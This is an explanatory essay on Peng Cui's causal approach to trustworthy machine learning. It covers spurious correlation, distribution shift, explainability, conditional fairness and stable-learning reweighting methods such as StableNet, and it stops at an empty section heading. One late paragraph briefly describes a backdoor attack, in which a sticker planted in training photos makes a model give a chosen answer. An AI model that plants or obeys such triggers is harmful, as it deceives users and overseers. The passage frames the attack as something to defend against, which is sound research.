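# Peng Cui's argument that trustworthy AI must rest on causes and not only on correlations

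## Peng Cui and the three sources of correlation in data

Peng Cui is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He argues that a machine-learning system deserves trust only when its predictions rest on causes, and that most systems rely instead on patterns that held in their training data and may not hold elsewhere. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2010 and is a tenured associate professor there. According to his biography for a summer-school course in Portugal, *Stable Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), he began combining causal statistics with machine learning in 2016. Much of his earlier reputation came from research on networks and multimedia. He has since presented his argument about causes at university seminars, machine-learning conferences and an industry forum, and in a 2022 article with the economist Susan Athey.

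The abstracts of his talks change little over the years. Cui (2019), in *Towards Explainable and Stable Prediction*, a talk at Peking University on 8 May, warned that the models that do best on a given training set usually exploit "subtle statistical relationships among features", which makes them prone to error on data with a different make-up. The wording comes almost unchanged from a paper he wrote with Kun Kuang, Athey and others the year before. On 10 June, according to SlidesLive (2019), a tutorial at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, opened with the same warning. The abstract of ICML's *Causal Inference and Stable Learning* adds the aim of drawing causal knowledge from observational data to make algorithms more stable and easier to interpret.

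He gave essentially that abstract twice more in March 2022. On the 3rd he spoke at an online forum that Tencent's AI lab and research institute helped to run. The programme, published by the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (2022), listed him on a panel with a legal scholar and a medical-AI scientist. Their topics were trustworthy AI, the legal requirements for explainability, and fairness, though none of his talk abstracts mentions fairness. On the 31st, Cui (2022) addressed Peking University's statistics centre. By the Portuguese course of July 2024, causality had become one of three perspectives. The other two were invariance (relations between features and outcome that stay the same across settings) and data heterogeneity (differences between subgroups inside one dataset).

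### Prediction, correlation and cause

A predictive model takes features (the pixels of a photo, a patient's age and income) and predicts an outcome (dog or no dog, survival or death). Developers fit it to training data and then score it on examples they held back. That score is a guide to later performance only under the i.i.d. assumption, which is that the training data and the later data are independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on.

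Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, blamed such shifts on how people gather data. Nobody fully controls that process, and developers usually have not seen the future data at training time, so they cannot know which way the shift will go.

A model learns correlations, so what carries over from one distribution to another depends on them. Correlation here means any statistical dependence between two variables, linear or not. Cui's claim that models learn correlations is uncontroversial. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes independent of his programme, states that every method it covers, except perhaps reinforcement learning, relies almost entirely on association.

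Cui, Kuang and Li give what they call a practical definition of causation in their tutorial slides *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, which are separate from the ICML abstract of the same title. They say that T causes Y if and only if changing T changes Y while everything else stays constant. "Everything else" has to mean everything that T does not alter. Otherwise, a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure would not count as preventing them, because holding blood pressure constant removes the effect.

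Zhang (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on causal graphs, puts the contrast in symbols. X causes Y if there are two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x_1)) \neq P(Y \mid do(X=x_2)),$$

where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. X and Y are merely associated if

$$P(Y \mid X=x_1) \neq P(Y \mid X=x_2),$$

where someone only observes X. Seeing grass in a photo may raise the odds that the animal is a dog. Laying turf under a cat does not.

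### Where correlations come from

Cui and his co-authors trace correlation to three sources. One is causation: summer raises ice-cream sales.

Another is confounding, in which a third variable affects both of the variables under study. Their example is a financial product. Income affects who receives an offer and also who accepts, so an analyst who ignores income will misjudge what the offer itself achieves. The offer presumably has some effect of its own as well, which means that a single correlation can have two sources at once. A cleaner case appears in a later Chinese tutorial by Kuang, Wu and colleagues, in *因果推理与大模型* ("Causal Reasoning and Large Models"): sales of ice cream and sunglasses rise and fall together because both follow the summer. In symbols, if z is the season and x and y are the two sales figures, then

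$$p(x,y) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Within any one season x and y are independent. Pool the seasons, and they move together.

The remaining source is selection bias, in which the two variables jointly affect whether a case gets into the dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a training set that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the dataset will show a link between genre and score that doesn't exist across all films. Cui's own example is the dog on the grass.

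Cui calls links from confounding and selection spurious correlations, and the slides describe only causation as "stable and explainable". The reasoning is roughly that a causal link comes from a mechanism that operates wherever the cause is present. Hot weather, for example, makes people want ice cream in one town just as in another. The link between ice-cream and sunglasses sales lasts only while both rise in summer, so it would fail at a shop in a ski resort, where sunglasses sell in winter. A link from selection lasts only as long as the data are collected in the same way. The heat also explains why ice-cream sales rose in July, which sunglasses sales cannot do. Kuang and Wu's tutorial keeps the same three-way division and adds that causal links can also guide decisions.

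### The dog on the grass

Shen and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from photos taken mostly on grass. It recognises another dog on grass but fails on a dog in snow. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. In a pool of 200 photos, the animal and the background are unrelated. A collector keeps 90% of the dogs on grass and 90% of the non-dog photos without grass, but only 10% of the rest. A second collector reverses these percentages.

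| | Whole pool | Training photos | Later photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, grass | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Dog, no grass | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| No dog, grass | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| No dog, no grass | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| "Grass means dog" is right | 50% | 90% | 10% |

In the training photos, 45 of the 50 dogs stand on grass, and only 5 of the 50 photos without dogs show any. The rule "grass means dog, no grass means no dog" therefore gets 90 of the 100 photos right. On the second collector's photos it gets 10 right, far worse than tossing a coin, even though nothing about dogs has changed.

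A model that could identify the animal perfectly from its shape would not need the grass, but real models make mistakes about shape. Suppose shape gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the background. A dog-like shape then multiplies the odds of "dog" by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and grass multiplies them by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). The most accurate model for the training photos therefore follows the grass when the two cues disagree. It gives the same answers as the crude grass rule, so it is right on 90% of the training photos and 10% of the later ones. A model that used only shape would have been right on 80% of both, but a developer who looked only at the training score would have rejected it.

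Better vision only partly solves the problem. If the model reads shape correctly 95% of the time, a dog-like shape multiplies the odds of a dog by 19 and outweighs the grass, so its classifications remain accurate. But grass still multiplies the odds by 9. When the shape is dog-like and there is no grass, the model estimates the chance of a dog at about 68%, while the true figure among the later photos is above 99%.

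The same leaning appears in models that have all the right inputs but combine them wrongly. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020), a later paper from Kuang's group, considers a linear regression that omits part of the true relation between the stable features and the outcome. If an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with the omitted part, the regression gives it a weight, which becomes misleading when the correlation changes. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the Peking University abstract, makes a similar point about the LASSO, a popular regression method that drops many variables to keep a model small. The weights of the remaining variables absorb some of the effects of the dropped ones, in proportions that depend on how the two sets correlate in the training data.

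In the slides, the model should have used the dog's nose, which has strong correlation and strong causation with the label, whereas grass has strong correlation but weak causation. "Causation" is a slightly odd word here, since a nose does not make an animal a dog. It fits better if the outcome is the label a human annotator would write, because painting out the nose might change that label. Kuang and colleagues recognize this difficulty, putting "causal" in quotation marks and suggesting that features such as a cat's ears and whiskers may be better described as having a structural relationship with the outcome.

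### Does the diagnosis hold?

Cui's three sources leave out chance, which can also produce a correlation. Suppose we have ten photos, five of them with dogs, and a background feature that appears in half of all photos regardless of the animal. The probability that it appears in at least four of the dog photos and at most one of the others is about 3.5%. Among 1,000 such features, about 35 will look like good dog detectors. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, lists small datasets and sampling noise among the origins of spurious correlation. It classes them as selection bias, although they involve no selection in Cui's sense. More data fixes this problem, but more photos from the same collector would not fix the grass problem.

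The counts in a table do not show what produced them. The 45 dogs on grass could come from a collector's preference for such pictures or from dog owners going to parks, in which case the dog is the cause of the grass in the picture. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that if "spurious" means non-causal, nobody can call a correlation spurious without first settling whether it is causal. A developer can use Cui's diagnosis to decide what kind of thing to look for, but finding it takes knowledge from outside the dataset.

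A well-known case retold by Hutson (2021) in *One Thing Leads to Another* casts doubt on the claim that causal links are stable. An algorithm trained on hospital records found that pneumonia patients with asthma did better than those without, because they received extra medical attention. By the interventionist definition this link is causal, since the asthma led to the extra attention and the attention improved the outcome. But the link is very unstable, since it would presumably vanish or reverse in a hospital that didn't give asthma patients extra attention.

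Cui has a reply available. The chance of recovery given both the asthma and the care may well be the same in every hospital, and what varies is only how much care asthma triggers. So the claim should be about the complete set of direct causes, and his technical papers do state it that way. Kuang and colleagues divide the features into stable ones, S, and noisy ones, V, and assume that

$$P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S)$$

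with the same right-hand side in every environment. But this is a premise. Shen and colleagues likewise write in their abstract that they work "under the assumption" that causal relationships are robust across domains, although a page later they call the stability of causal variables "well recognized". No experiment in either paper could establish it in general, and it fails whenever the mechanism itself changes, as when a new drug alters how a disease responds to treatment.

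A link can also be stable without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames* gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Moving the water would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the strict sense, but a forecaster could still rely on it because it rests on an astronomical regularity. Confounding makes a link fragile only if the confounder, or its effect on the two variables, is liable to change.

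Cui defines causation by what happens when someone changes T, so the stability of causes is a claim about the world. It is plausible for dogs' noses and doubtful for hospital routines, and someone has to check it case by case. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an approach that instead calls a correlation causal if it holds in both training and test data, and spurious if it does not. This makes it true by definition that only causal correlations are stable, but the tide would then count as a cause of the moonlight.

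## From spurious correlation to instability, opacity and unfairness

In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cui and Athey argue that causality is useful for prediction as well as decision-making, wherever stability, explainability and fairness matter. Causal inference is usually used to inform decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug or raise the minimum wage. It can seem unnecessary for forecasting, because a correlation may be enough to make a good prediction. A falling barometer, for example, predicts rain without causing it.

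That condition excludes many models. A shop that refits its sales forecast every night, and loses a few euros on a bad guess, may reasonably want only accuracy. Cui is concerned with other uses, and in their slides, Cui and colleagues describe machine learning as moving from "performance driven" to "risk sensitive" areas.

Athey had tied the same properties to causal models some years earlier. In her 2018 slides, *Counterfactual Inference*, she called an ideal causal model "by definition stable, interpretable". She was more guarded about fairness, writing that many aspects of discrimination have to do with correlation and causation. She also listed three obstacles to reaching that ideal: few natural experiments, unrecorded confounders, and analysts who do not know the right form of the model.

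She also pointed out that anyone can score a predictive model on held-out data without a theory of the subject, but a causal effect never appears in the test set. The analyst therefore has nothing to score the estimate against and has to rely on assumptions. A developer who moves from correlations to causes loses some of the easiest evidence that a model works.

### Which shifts a causal model survives

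If causal links hold everywhere, as Cui assumes, a model built on them should stay accurate when the data shift.

Cui and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cancer survival. The developers train it at a city hospital, where richer patients survive more often, and then test it at a university hospital, where income is a much weaker predictor of survival. The slides attribute the model's failure at the second hospital to correlation. But richer patients probably survived more often at the city hospital because they could pay for better treatment. Income would then be a cause whose effect depends on how the hospital allocates care, like asthma in the pneumonia records.

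Invented figures can illustrate how much a causal model helps. Suppose intensive treatment saves 80% of patients and basic treatment 50%, at both hospitals. The city hospital gives intensive treatment to 90% of its rich patients and 30% of its poor ones, so 77% of the rich survive and 59% of the poor. The university hospital gives it to 60% of patients regardless of income, so 68% of each group survive. A model that predicts survival from treatment is accurate at both hospitals, whereas one that learned to predict it from income at the city hospital overestimates survival among the university hospital's rich patients by nine percentage points and underestimates it among the poor by the same amount.

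So the treatment model remains reliable if who gets which treatment changes, but not if how well the treatments work changes. It is also no help with a treatment that the city hospital never used. If the hospital did not record treatments, the developers cannot build this model and have to go back to using income.

A less obvious failure comes from the way a hospital keeps its records. Suppose a third hospital treats patients exactly as well as the others but loses the files of half of those who die. Among the remaining files, the survival rate is 89% for intensive treatment and 67% for basic. The model uses the right cause, but its predictions no longer match the data because selection now depends on the outcome: patients who died are less likely to be included. This matters for Cui's argument because selection is one of the sources of spurious correlation he identifies.

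Cui could reply that changes in who gets what are very common and that protection against them is worth having, which seems right. But developers who have not seen the future data cannot know whether the coming shift is a kind their model can handle. In *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, Wang (2022) raised the same difficulty about a wider family of methods, all of which try to keep the stable parts of the data and discard the rest. Wang wrote that it is unclear "which, if any" of them will work for a particular real-world shift.

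### Two meanings of "explainable"

In their slides, Cui and colleagues make two complaints about explainability: most machine-learning models are black boxes, and correlation is "not explainable". These are different problems. A model is a black box if nobody can follow how it gets from the inputs to the answer. A correlation fails to explain an outcome if the feature has nothing to do with why the outcome occurs.

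The rule "grass means dog" is easy to follow, but grass does not explain why the animal is a dog. A network with a billion weights that used only noses, ears and whiskers would have the right features, but no person could follow its calculation. Cui's argument is about whether a model uses real causes, and it gives no reason to expect that a person will be able to follow how the model works.

Other researchers work on readability directly, without necessarily considering causes. Deng's *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025) proposes to explain a neural network through the interactions between its inputs, meaning the combinations that reinforce one another. If the method works, it should describe a network that relies on grass as faithfully as one that relies on noses. Cynthia Rudin, a leading figure in interpretable machine learning, argues instead for models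 that are not black boxes. The title of AIhub's interview with her, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), refers to collections of models that do about equally well on the same data. Models in the same set can rely on quite different features. A developer who picks the simplest one gets a model that people can read, but there is no guarantee that it uses causes.

Simplifying a model can make it easier to read but make its weights a worse guide to cause and effect. Athey warned that regularization, which penalizes a model for being complicated, produces omitted-variable bias. Kuang and colleagues found the same fault in the LASSO.

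Causes do matter for what a reader can do with an explanation. Athey's slides contain a good example from search advertising. For searches on "viagra", an ordinary regression estimated that the second advertising position got 28% as many clicks as the top position. When she used only changes in position that came from past experiments, the estimate was 66%. Both numbers are equally easy to read, but an advertiser who believed the first would pay far too much for the top spot. For searches on "iphone", the two methods gave 66% and 67%, so relying on correlation sometimes does no harm, though nobody could have known that without the experiments.

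This suggests a narrower version of the link. People who want to act on an explanation, such as loan applicants asking what to change, need a causal one. But an auditor checking whether the model relies on grass needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, even if the model is bad. DataFunSummit's *Key Takeaways from the Causal Inference Summit*, an attendee's summary of an industry event in China, lists "actionability" as a problem separate from explainability and credits researchers "such as" Cui with identifying both. Much of what causality contributes here seems to belong under actionability.

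### Proxies, causes and fairness

On fairness, Athey argued that performance depends on things like ability and willingness to take risks. Gender and race may correlate with factors that shift these, she wrote, but their direct effects are relatively limited. A model based on the real causes would then gain little predictive value from a person's group or any proxy for it.

Deleting the group label from the data does not achieve this. Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay, and repayment depends only on income. Of people with high incomes, 90% repay, and of people with low incomes, 60% do. The population is split equally between group A, where 80% have high incomes, and group B, where 40% do. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 90% live in the south. Within each group, income is unrelated to address.

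The lender sees only the postcode, not group or income. About 83% of northerners repay and 73% of southerners. If the lender requires an expected repayment rate of 80%, everyone in the north gets a loan and nobody in the south does, so 90% of group A and 10% of group B get loans. A southerner with a high income, who would repay nine times out of ten, is refused. The postcode carries information about group, and through group about income, but it has no effect on repayment.

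Once the lender can see incomes, the postcode drops out of the model, and the lender approves everyone with a high income, which is 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The southerner with a high income now gets the loan, an improvement that supports Cui and Athey. The model also passes a kind of test found in the University of Chicago's *Causality for Credible AI*, a research project separate from Cui's. In the project's example, a medical diagnosis should not change when someone edits the patient's zipcode.

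But half of the gap between the groups remains, and its cause may be unjust. Suppose that for decades employers have paid members of group B less for the same work. Income still affects repayment, so a causal model will use it, and members of group B will keep getting fewer loans because of what employers did. If the link between income and repayment is as stable as Cui hopes, this will happen in every city where the lender does business.

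Whether the lender should correct for wage discrimination depends on who owes what to whom, and knowing that income causes repayment does not settle that. One could argue, perhaps rightly, that the lender has predicted correctly and that employers and courts should put the discrimination right.

### Conditional fairness

Cui's group had offered a way of handling such cases two years before the article with Athey. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, begin with a famous dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but the picture changed once analysts took into account which departments people had applied to. Xu and colleagues regard the part of the gap that comes from the choice of department as fair. They call such characteristics fair variables, and define a prediction $\hat{Y}$ as conditionally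 fair if

$$\hat{Y} \perp S \mid F,$$

where S is the protected attribute, such as gender, and F stands for the fair variables. In words, among people with the same fair variables, the prediction must not depend on the protected attribute. To measure how far a model falls short, they take the difference in favourable predictions between the two groups at each value of F and average its size:

$$\Delta CF = \sum_f \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, F=f) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, F=f)\right| P(F=f).$$

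Two older definitions turn out to be special cases. With no fair variables at all, the condition becomes demographic parity, under which both groups must receive favourable predictions at the same rate. If F is the true outcome, it becomes equalized odds, under which the rates must match among people who in fact repay, and also among those who do not. Here are the three measures for the invented lender, in percentage points, with income as the fair variable:

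| | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Conditional fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending by postcode | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Lending by income | 40 | 36 | 0 |

All three measures show that the postcode rule is unfair. They give completely different results for the income rule, only because income is on the list of fair variables.

To train a model that meets the condition, Xu and colleagues add a second network that learns to predict the protected attribute from the fair variables and the model's internal summary of each person. Training penalizes the model when these predictions are accurate, and a single setting controls how much of the model's own accuracy to give up for fairness. The team tested this on three standard datasets. For predicting income, the protected attribute was gender and the fair variable was occupation. For predicting a prestigious job, they were gender and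 education, and for predicting reoffending, they were race and the degree of the criminal charge.

Their method beat the alternative on conditional fairness. The team had adapted that alternative from equalized odds themselves, because no existing method in their comparison handled the task directly. On reoffending, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and on the other two datasets it reached levels of fairness that the alternative did not. The advantage was clearest with occupation, which has 14 categories. On the two older definitions of fairness, their method did about as well as existing methods. The team did not test whether a model that is fair on one population remains fair on another, so the experiments do not connect fairness with stability.

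The definition leaves open the hardest question, which is which variables count as fair. Xu and colleagues say that decision-makers or inspectors may choose them, and describe them as things like a person's own choices. But a defendant does not choose the degree of the charge. If prosecutors charge one race more severely for the same conduct, a model that treats the charge as a fair variable can satisfy the condition perfectly and still pass on that disparity.

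This answer also involves surprisingly little causality. Researchers have proposed causal definitions of fairness, which start from a diagram of what affects what and mark each path from the protected attribute to the outcome as fair or unfair. Xu and colleagues decline to use these definitions because they require very strong assumptions and do not scale. They show that their own condition agrees with a causal definition in a simple admissions example, and leave the deeper connections to future work. So Cui's own group chose a statistical condition for fairness over a causal one, for the practical reasons one would expect from Athey's list of obstacles.

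### Are robustness and explainability preconditions of safety?

In his abstract for the Tencent forum of March 2022, as printed by Jiqizhixin, Cui called stability and robustness to data shifts "of paramount importance", but he did not call them preconditions for safe or trustworthy AI. The prospect of models being used in hospitals and courts can easily lead to the stronger claim that they must be robust and explainable before anyone can call them safe or trustworthy. The forum, which included a panel on trustworthy AI, explainability and fairness, broadly followed this reasoning. Six weeks earlier, Tencent Research Institute (2022) had announced a report on opening the algorithmic black box in *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* ("Tencent Releases China's First Explainable AI Report").

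It is easier to defend robustness than explainability as a requirement for trustworthy AI. A model that breaks under conditions it will certainly meet is not safe to use, though it need only be robust to those conditions. Explainability is not always needed for trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it had a good record. People can also check some answers without knowing how they were produced, such as a proposed route on a map. An explanation matters most when a system has no long record in the conditions at hand and nobody can easily check its answers. Many medical and legal uses are like that, so it is plausible that AI must be explainable to be trustworthy in those uses.

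Robustness and interpretability together are not enough to make an AI system trustworthy. A model could identify political dissidents from their phone records with the same accuracy in every province, and give a clear causal account of each identification. Its robustness would make it more dangerous. A recommendation system could likewise model exactly what keeps people watching and still serve them badly, because its owner set it to maximize viewing time. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Peking University survey of how to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, lists four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The last two cover these cases.

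Cui and his co-authors speak of risk more often than of safety, and they mainly mean the risk that a model will do well in testing but go wrong in use. In the summary of his 2024 course, Cui described this as distribution shifts that impair a model's performance after deployment. His article with Athey adds the risk of unfair treatment. In all these cases, the developer means well and nobody deliberately causes the changes in the world.

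Others give longer lists than Cui's of what makes AI untrustworthy. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of slides from the Chinese research institute CAICT, Wang Yuntao (2023) included deepfakes, leaks of personal data, and a pair of specially made glasses that reportedly fooled the face recognition on 19 phones. According to Qianlong's *可信能力将成为AI下一个"决胜点"* (2026) ("Trustworthiness Will Be AI's Next Deciding Factor"), speakers at a scientists' forum that year discussed algorithmic bias, data security, invented content, misuse and a widening gap between people with AI and people without it. Causal prediction addresses the bias, at least in part, but does little to prevent misuse or data leaks.

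Deliberate attacks are a borderline case. Sheng Li, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, connects causal inference with defence against backdoor attacks, according to the university's article *Sheng Li delivers plenary address on causality, trustworthy AI at ICSTA 2025* (2025). In a typical backdoor attack, someone plants a mark in the training data, such as a small sticker on some photos, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the mark appears. This deliberately creates a spurious correlation, and a model that ignored non-causal features would ignore the sticker too. The glasses are a harder case because they disguise the face itself, which a causal model of identity should rely on.

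## Stable learning as the remedy, and how it did in tests

Cui's remedy for spurious correlations is a family of training methods he calls stable learning. They are meant to produce a model whose accuracy varies little across future datasets. The main technique, sample reweighting, counts some training examples more heavily than others so that the features no longer predict one another. The developer needs no data from the setting where the model will be used and does not have to specify which features are causes.

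### From drug studies to photos of dogs

The idea comes from studies that estimate the effect of a treatment without random assignment. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, which makes age a confounder. An analyst can give extra weight to the young patients who took the drug and the old ones who did not, until the treated and untreated groups have the same average age. Statisticians call this balancing the confounders. If no unrecorded confounder remains, the difference in recovery between the weighted groups estimates the drug's effect.

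In a drug study the analyst knows which variable is the treatment. A developer with a table of features usually doesn't, so Kuang and colleagues treat each feature in turn as if it were the drug and all the others as confounders. They look for one set of weights that balances all these comparisons at once. With features coded as 0 or 1, they minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W\odot X_{j})}{W^{T}X_{j}}-\frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W\odot(1-X_{j}))}{W^{T}(1-X_{j})}\right\|_2^2,$$

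where $W$ holds one weight per example, $X_j$ is the column for feature $j$, $X_{-j}$ holds the other features, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The two fractions are the weighted averages of the other features among examples that have feature $j$ and among examples that lack it. When the sum reaches zero, no two features correlate.

The predictive model is a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Its coefficients $\beta$ minimize the weighted loss

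$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \log\left(1+\exp\left((1-2Y_i)X_i\beta\right)\right),$$

and the algorithm adjusts $W$ and $\beta$ together, with a cap on the weights so that a few examples cannot dominate.

The photos of dogs on grass show what the weights do. Suppose for now that shape determines the label exactly. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the features balance if each example's weight is one divided by the probability of its combination of features. Scaled so that they average 1, the weights come to 5/9 for the common photos and 5 for the rare ones:

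| Training photos | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, grass | 45 | 5/9 | 25 |
| Dog, no grass | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| No dog, grass | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| No dog, no grass | 45 | 5/9 | 25 |

In the weighted data the grass rule is right half the time, no better than a coin, while shape is still always right.

The price is a noisier estimate, because ten photos now carry half the total weight. A single wrong label among them does as much damage as nine wrong labels among the common photos. A usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

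$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{90\,(5/9)^2+10\cdot 5^2}=36,$$

so a weighted average over the 100 photos is about as noisy as a plain average over 36. If the collector's preference were 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the figure would fall to about 4. With no dogs off the grass at all, no weights could help.

### Where the weights fail

The example worked only because shape determined the label. In the example's original form, shape gave the right answer 80% of the time. Weighting those photos to make shape and grass independent lowers shape's accuracy to 64%, while the grass rule is still right on about 83% of the weighted photos. A model trained on them would still follow the grass.

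This happens because the weights depend only on the features. They can change how often each combination of shape and grass occurs, but not how often a given combination goes with a dog. The collector chose photos by looking at the animal, so in the training data grass carries information about the label that shape does not. Kuang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that noisy features add no information about the label once the stable ones are known. Cui's favourite illustration therefore breaks the assumption behind his remedy, unless the model can identify the animal perfectly from its shape. The team simulated this kind of selection, noting that it violates the assumption, and their method still predicted more stably than ordinary logistic regression.

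When the assumption holds, ordinary training may be enough. Kuang and colleagues say that simple regression recovers the right relation when there are a few discrete features and plenty of data. Reweighting is for cases where the assumption holds but there are many features, the data are limited or the model is too simple.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* that the right adjustment depends on how the spurious correlation arose. They use images of digits in which colour correlates with the label. Adjusting for colour adds bias if a hidden common cause produced the correlation, but removes bias if the correlation comes from conditioning on a common effect, as with selection. They build a different weighting method for the second case and report gains on several image benchmarks. Their argument suggests that a single method is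 unlikely to work without any knowledge of how the data arose.

Balancing gets harder as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million possible combinations, and exact balance requires every combination to appear in the data, which Kuang and colleagues call a strong assumption. Their full algorithm relaxes it with an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses the features into a shorter summary.

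The researchers tested the method on reactions to a handbag advertisement on the Chinese app WeChat, with 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. They trained models on users in their twenties and tested them on four age groups. The new method did about as well as ordinary logistic regression among users in their twenties, and it had the lowest error among the three older groups. But its error varied more across the groups than that of its rivals, which stable learning should prevent. The researchers attributed this to differences in the share of users in each age group who liked the advertisement. After they resampled the data to equalize those shares, their method's error varied less than that of its rivals.

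### StableNet

A neural network builds its own features from a photo's pixels, since the photo has no ready-made columns for "nose" or "grass". These features can depend on each other in ways that ordinary correlation misses. For example, if a feature's values are symmetric around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the feature determines the square.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, extended reweighting to such networks under the name StableNet. They pass each feature through several randomly chosen waves, known as random Fourier features:

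$$h(x)=\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim \text{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

If two features are independent, then so are any waves made from them. A covariance between the waves therefore reveals a dependence, even a curved one. Five waves per feature are enough in practice, according to Zhang and colleagues. For features $A$ and $B$, with waves $u$ and $v$, the weighted covariance is

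$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;w}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i u(A_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j u(A_j)\Big)^{T}\Big(w_i v(B_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j v(B_j)\Big).$$

StableNet chooses non-negative weights that sum to $n$ and minimize the squared size of this matrix, added up over all pairs of the network's features $Z$:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\hat\Sigma_{Z_iZ_j;w}\right\|_F^2 .$$

StableNet alternates between training the network on the weighted photos and recomputing the weights for the network's new features. Because the network trains on small batches, StableNet also keeps a running summary of features and weights from earlier batches. It needs the photo weights only during training.

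The team compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18, a small image network, on four datasets. PACS contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photo collections, NICO shows objects in different contexts, and MNIST-M places handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In most tests the networks trained on some styles or contexts and then faced one they had not seen. These are the percentages of correct answers:

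| Training data | Dataset | ResNet-18 | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of similar size | PACS | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| Sources of similar size | VLCS | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| One source dominates | PACS | 72.9 | 79.7 |
| One source dominates | VLCS | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Dominant source differs by category | PACS | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| Dominant source differs by category | VLCS | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Dominant context differs by category | NICO | 51.7 | 59.8 |
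| Misleading backgrounds on 95% of digits | MNIST-M | 66.1 | 75.5 |

These were sizeable gains for 2021. The best evidence that they came from removing spurious correlations is the digit test, where StableNet's lead grew from only 0.4 points with random backgrounds to over nine points with the most misleading ones. Maps of which pixels influenced the answers also showed that the ordinary network relied on water around dogs, while StableNet relied mostly on the dogs. However, with sources of similar size, a rival method called RSC scored slightly higher on PACS.

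### What the theory proves

Why should independent features lead to stable predictions? Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, a paper with Cui as a co-author, explain reweighting as a way of selecting variables. They assume covariate shift: the mix of features changes, but the relation between features and outcome does not. They also assume that later data contain no combination of features that was impossible in training. They then define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set $S$ of features for which

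$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

In words, someone who knows $S$ cannot improve the average prediction by looking at the rest of the features $X$.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect weights, a weighted linear regression gives a coefficient of exactly zero to every feature outside this set. For each feature inside it, some choice of balancing weights gives a nonzero coefficient. This holds even if the true relation is not linear. The result for features inside the set is weaker because the algorithm may not find suitable weights, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in rare cases it misses a relevant feature. The definitions also may not extend to problems with more than two categories, such as telling ten digits apart.

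In simulations with ten features, five of them stable, the reweighting methods identified the stable features more reliably than the standard selection methods they were compared with. A network trained on those five features also predicted best in new environments.

The theory does not show that the selected features are causes. Xu and colleagues define the minimal stable set by prediction alone, and it matches the direct causes only under the added assumption that the outcome is a function of $S$ plus noise unrelated to any feature. For example, diabetes makes high blood pressure more likely, so blood pressure will usually improve a prediction of diabetes even when the data also include the causes of diabetes. It then belongs to the minimal stable set although it is an effect.

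They also prove that any set of features containing the minimal stable set is stable, so the full set always is. If the shift is of the kind they assume, a flexible model with enough data therefore does no worse by using every feature. Dropping features helps only when there is too little data or the model isn't flexible enough.

### Causal features on real tasks

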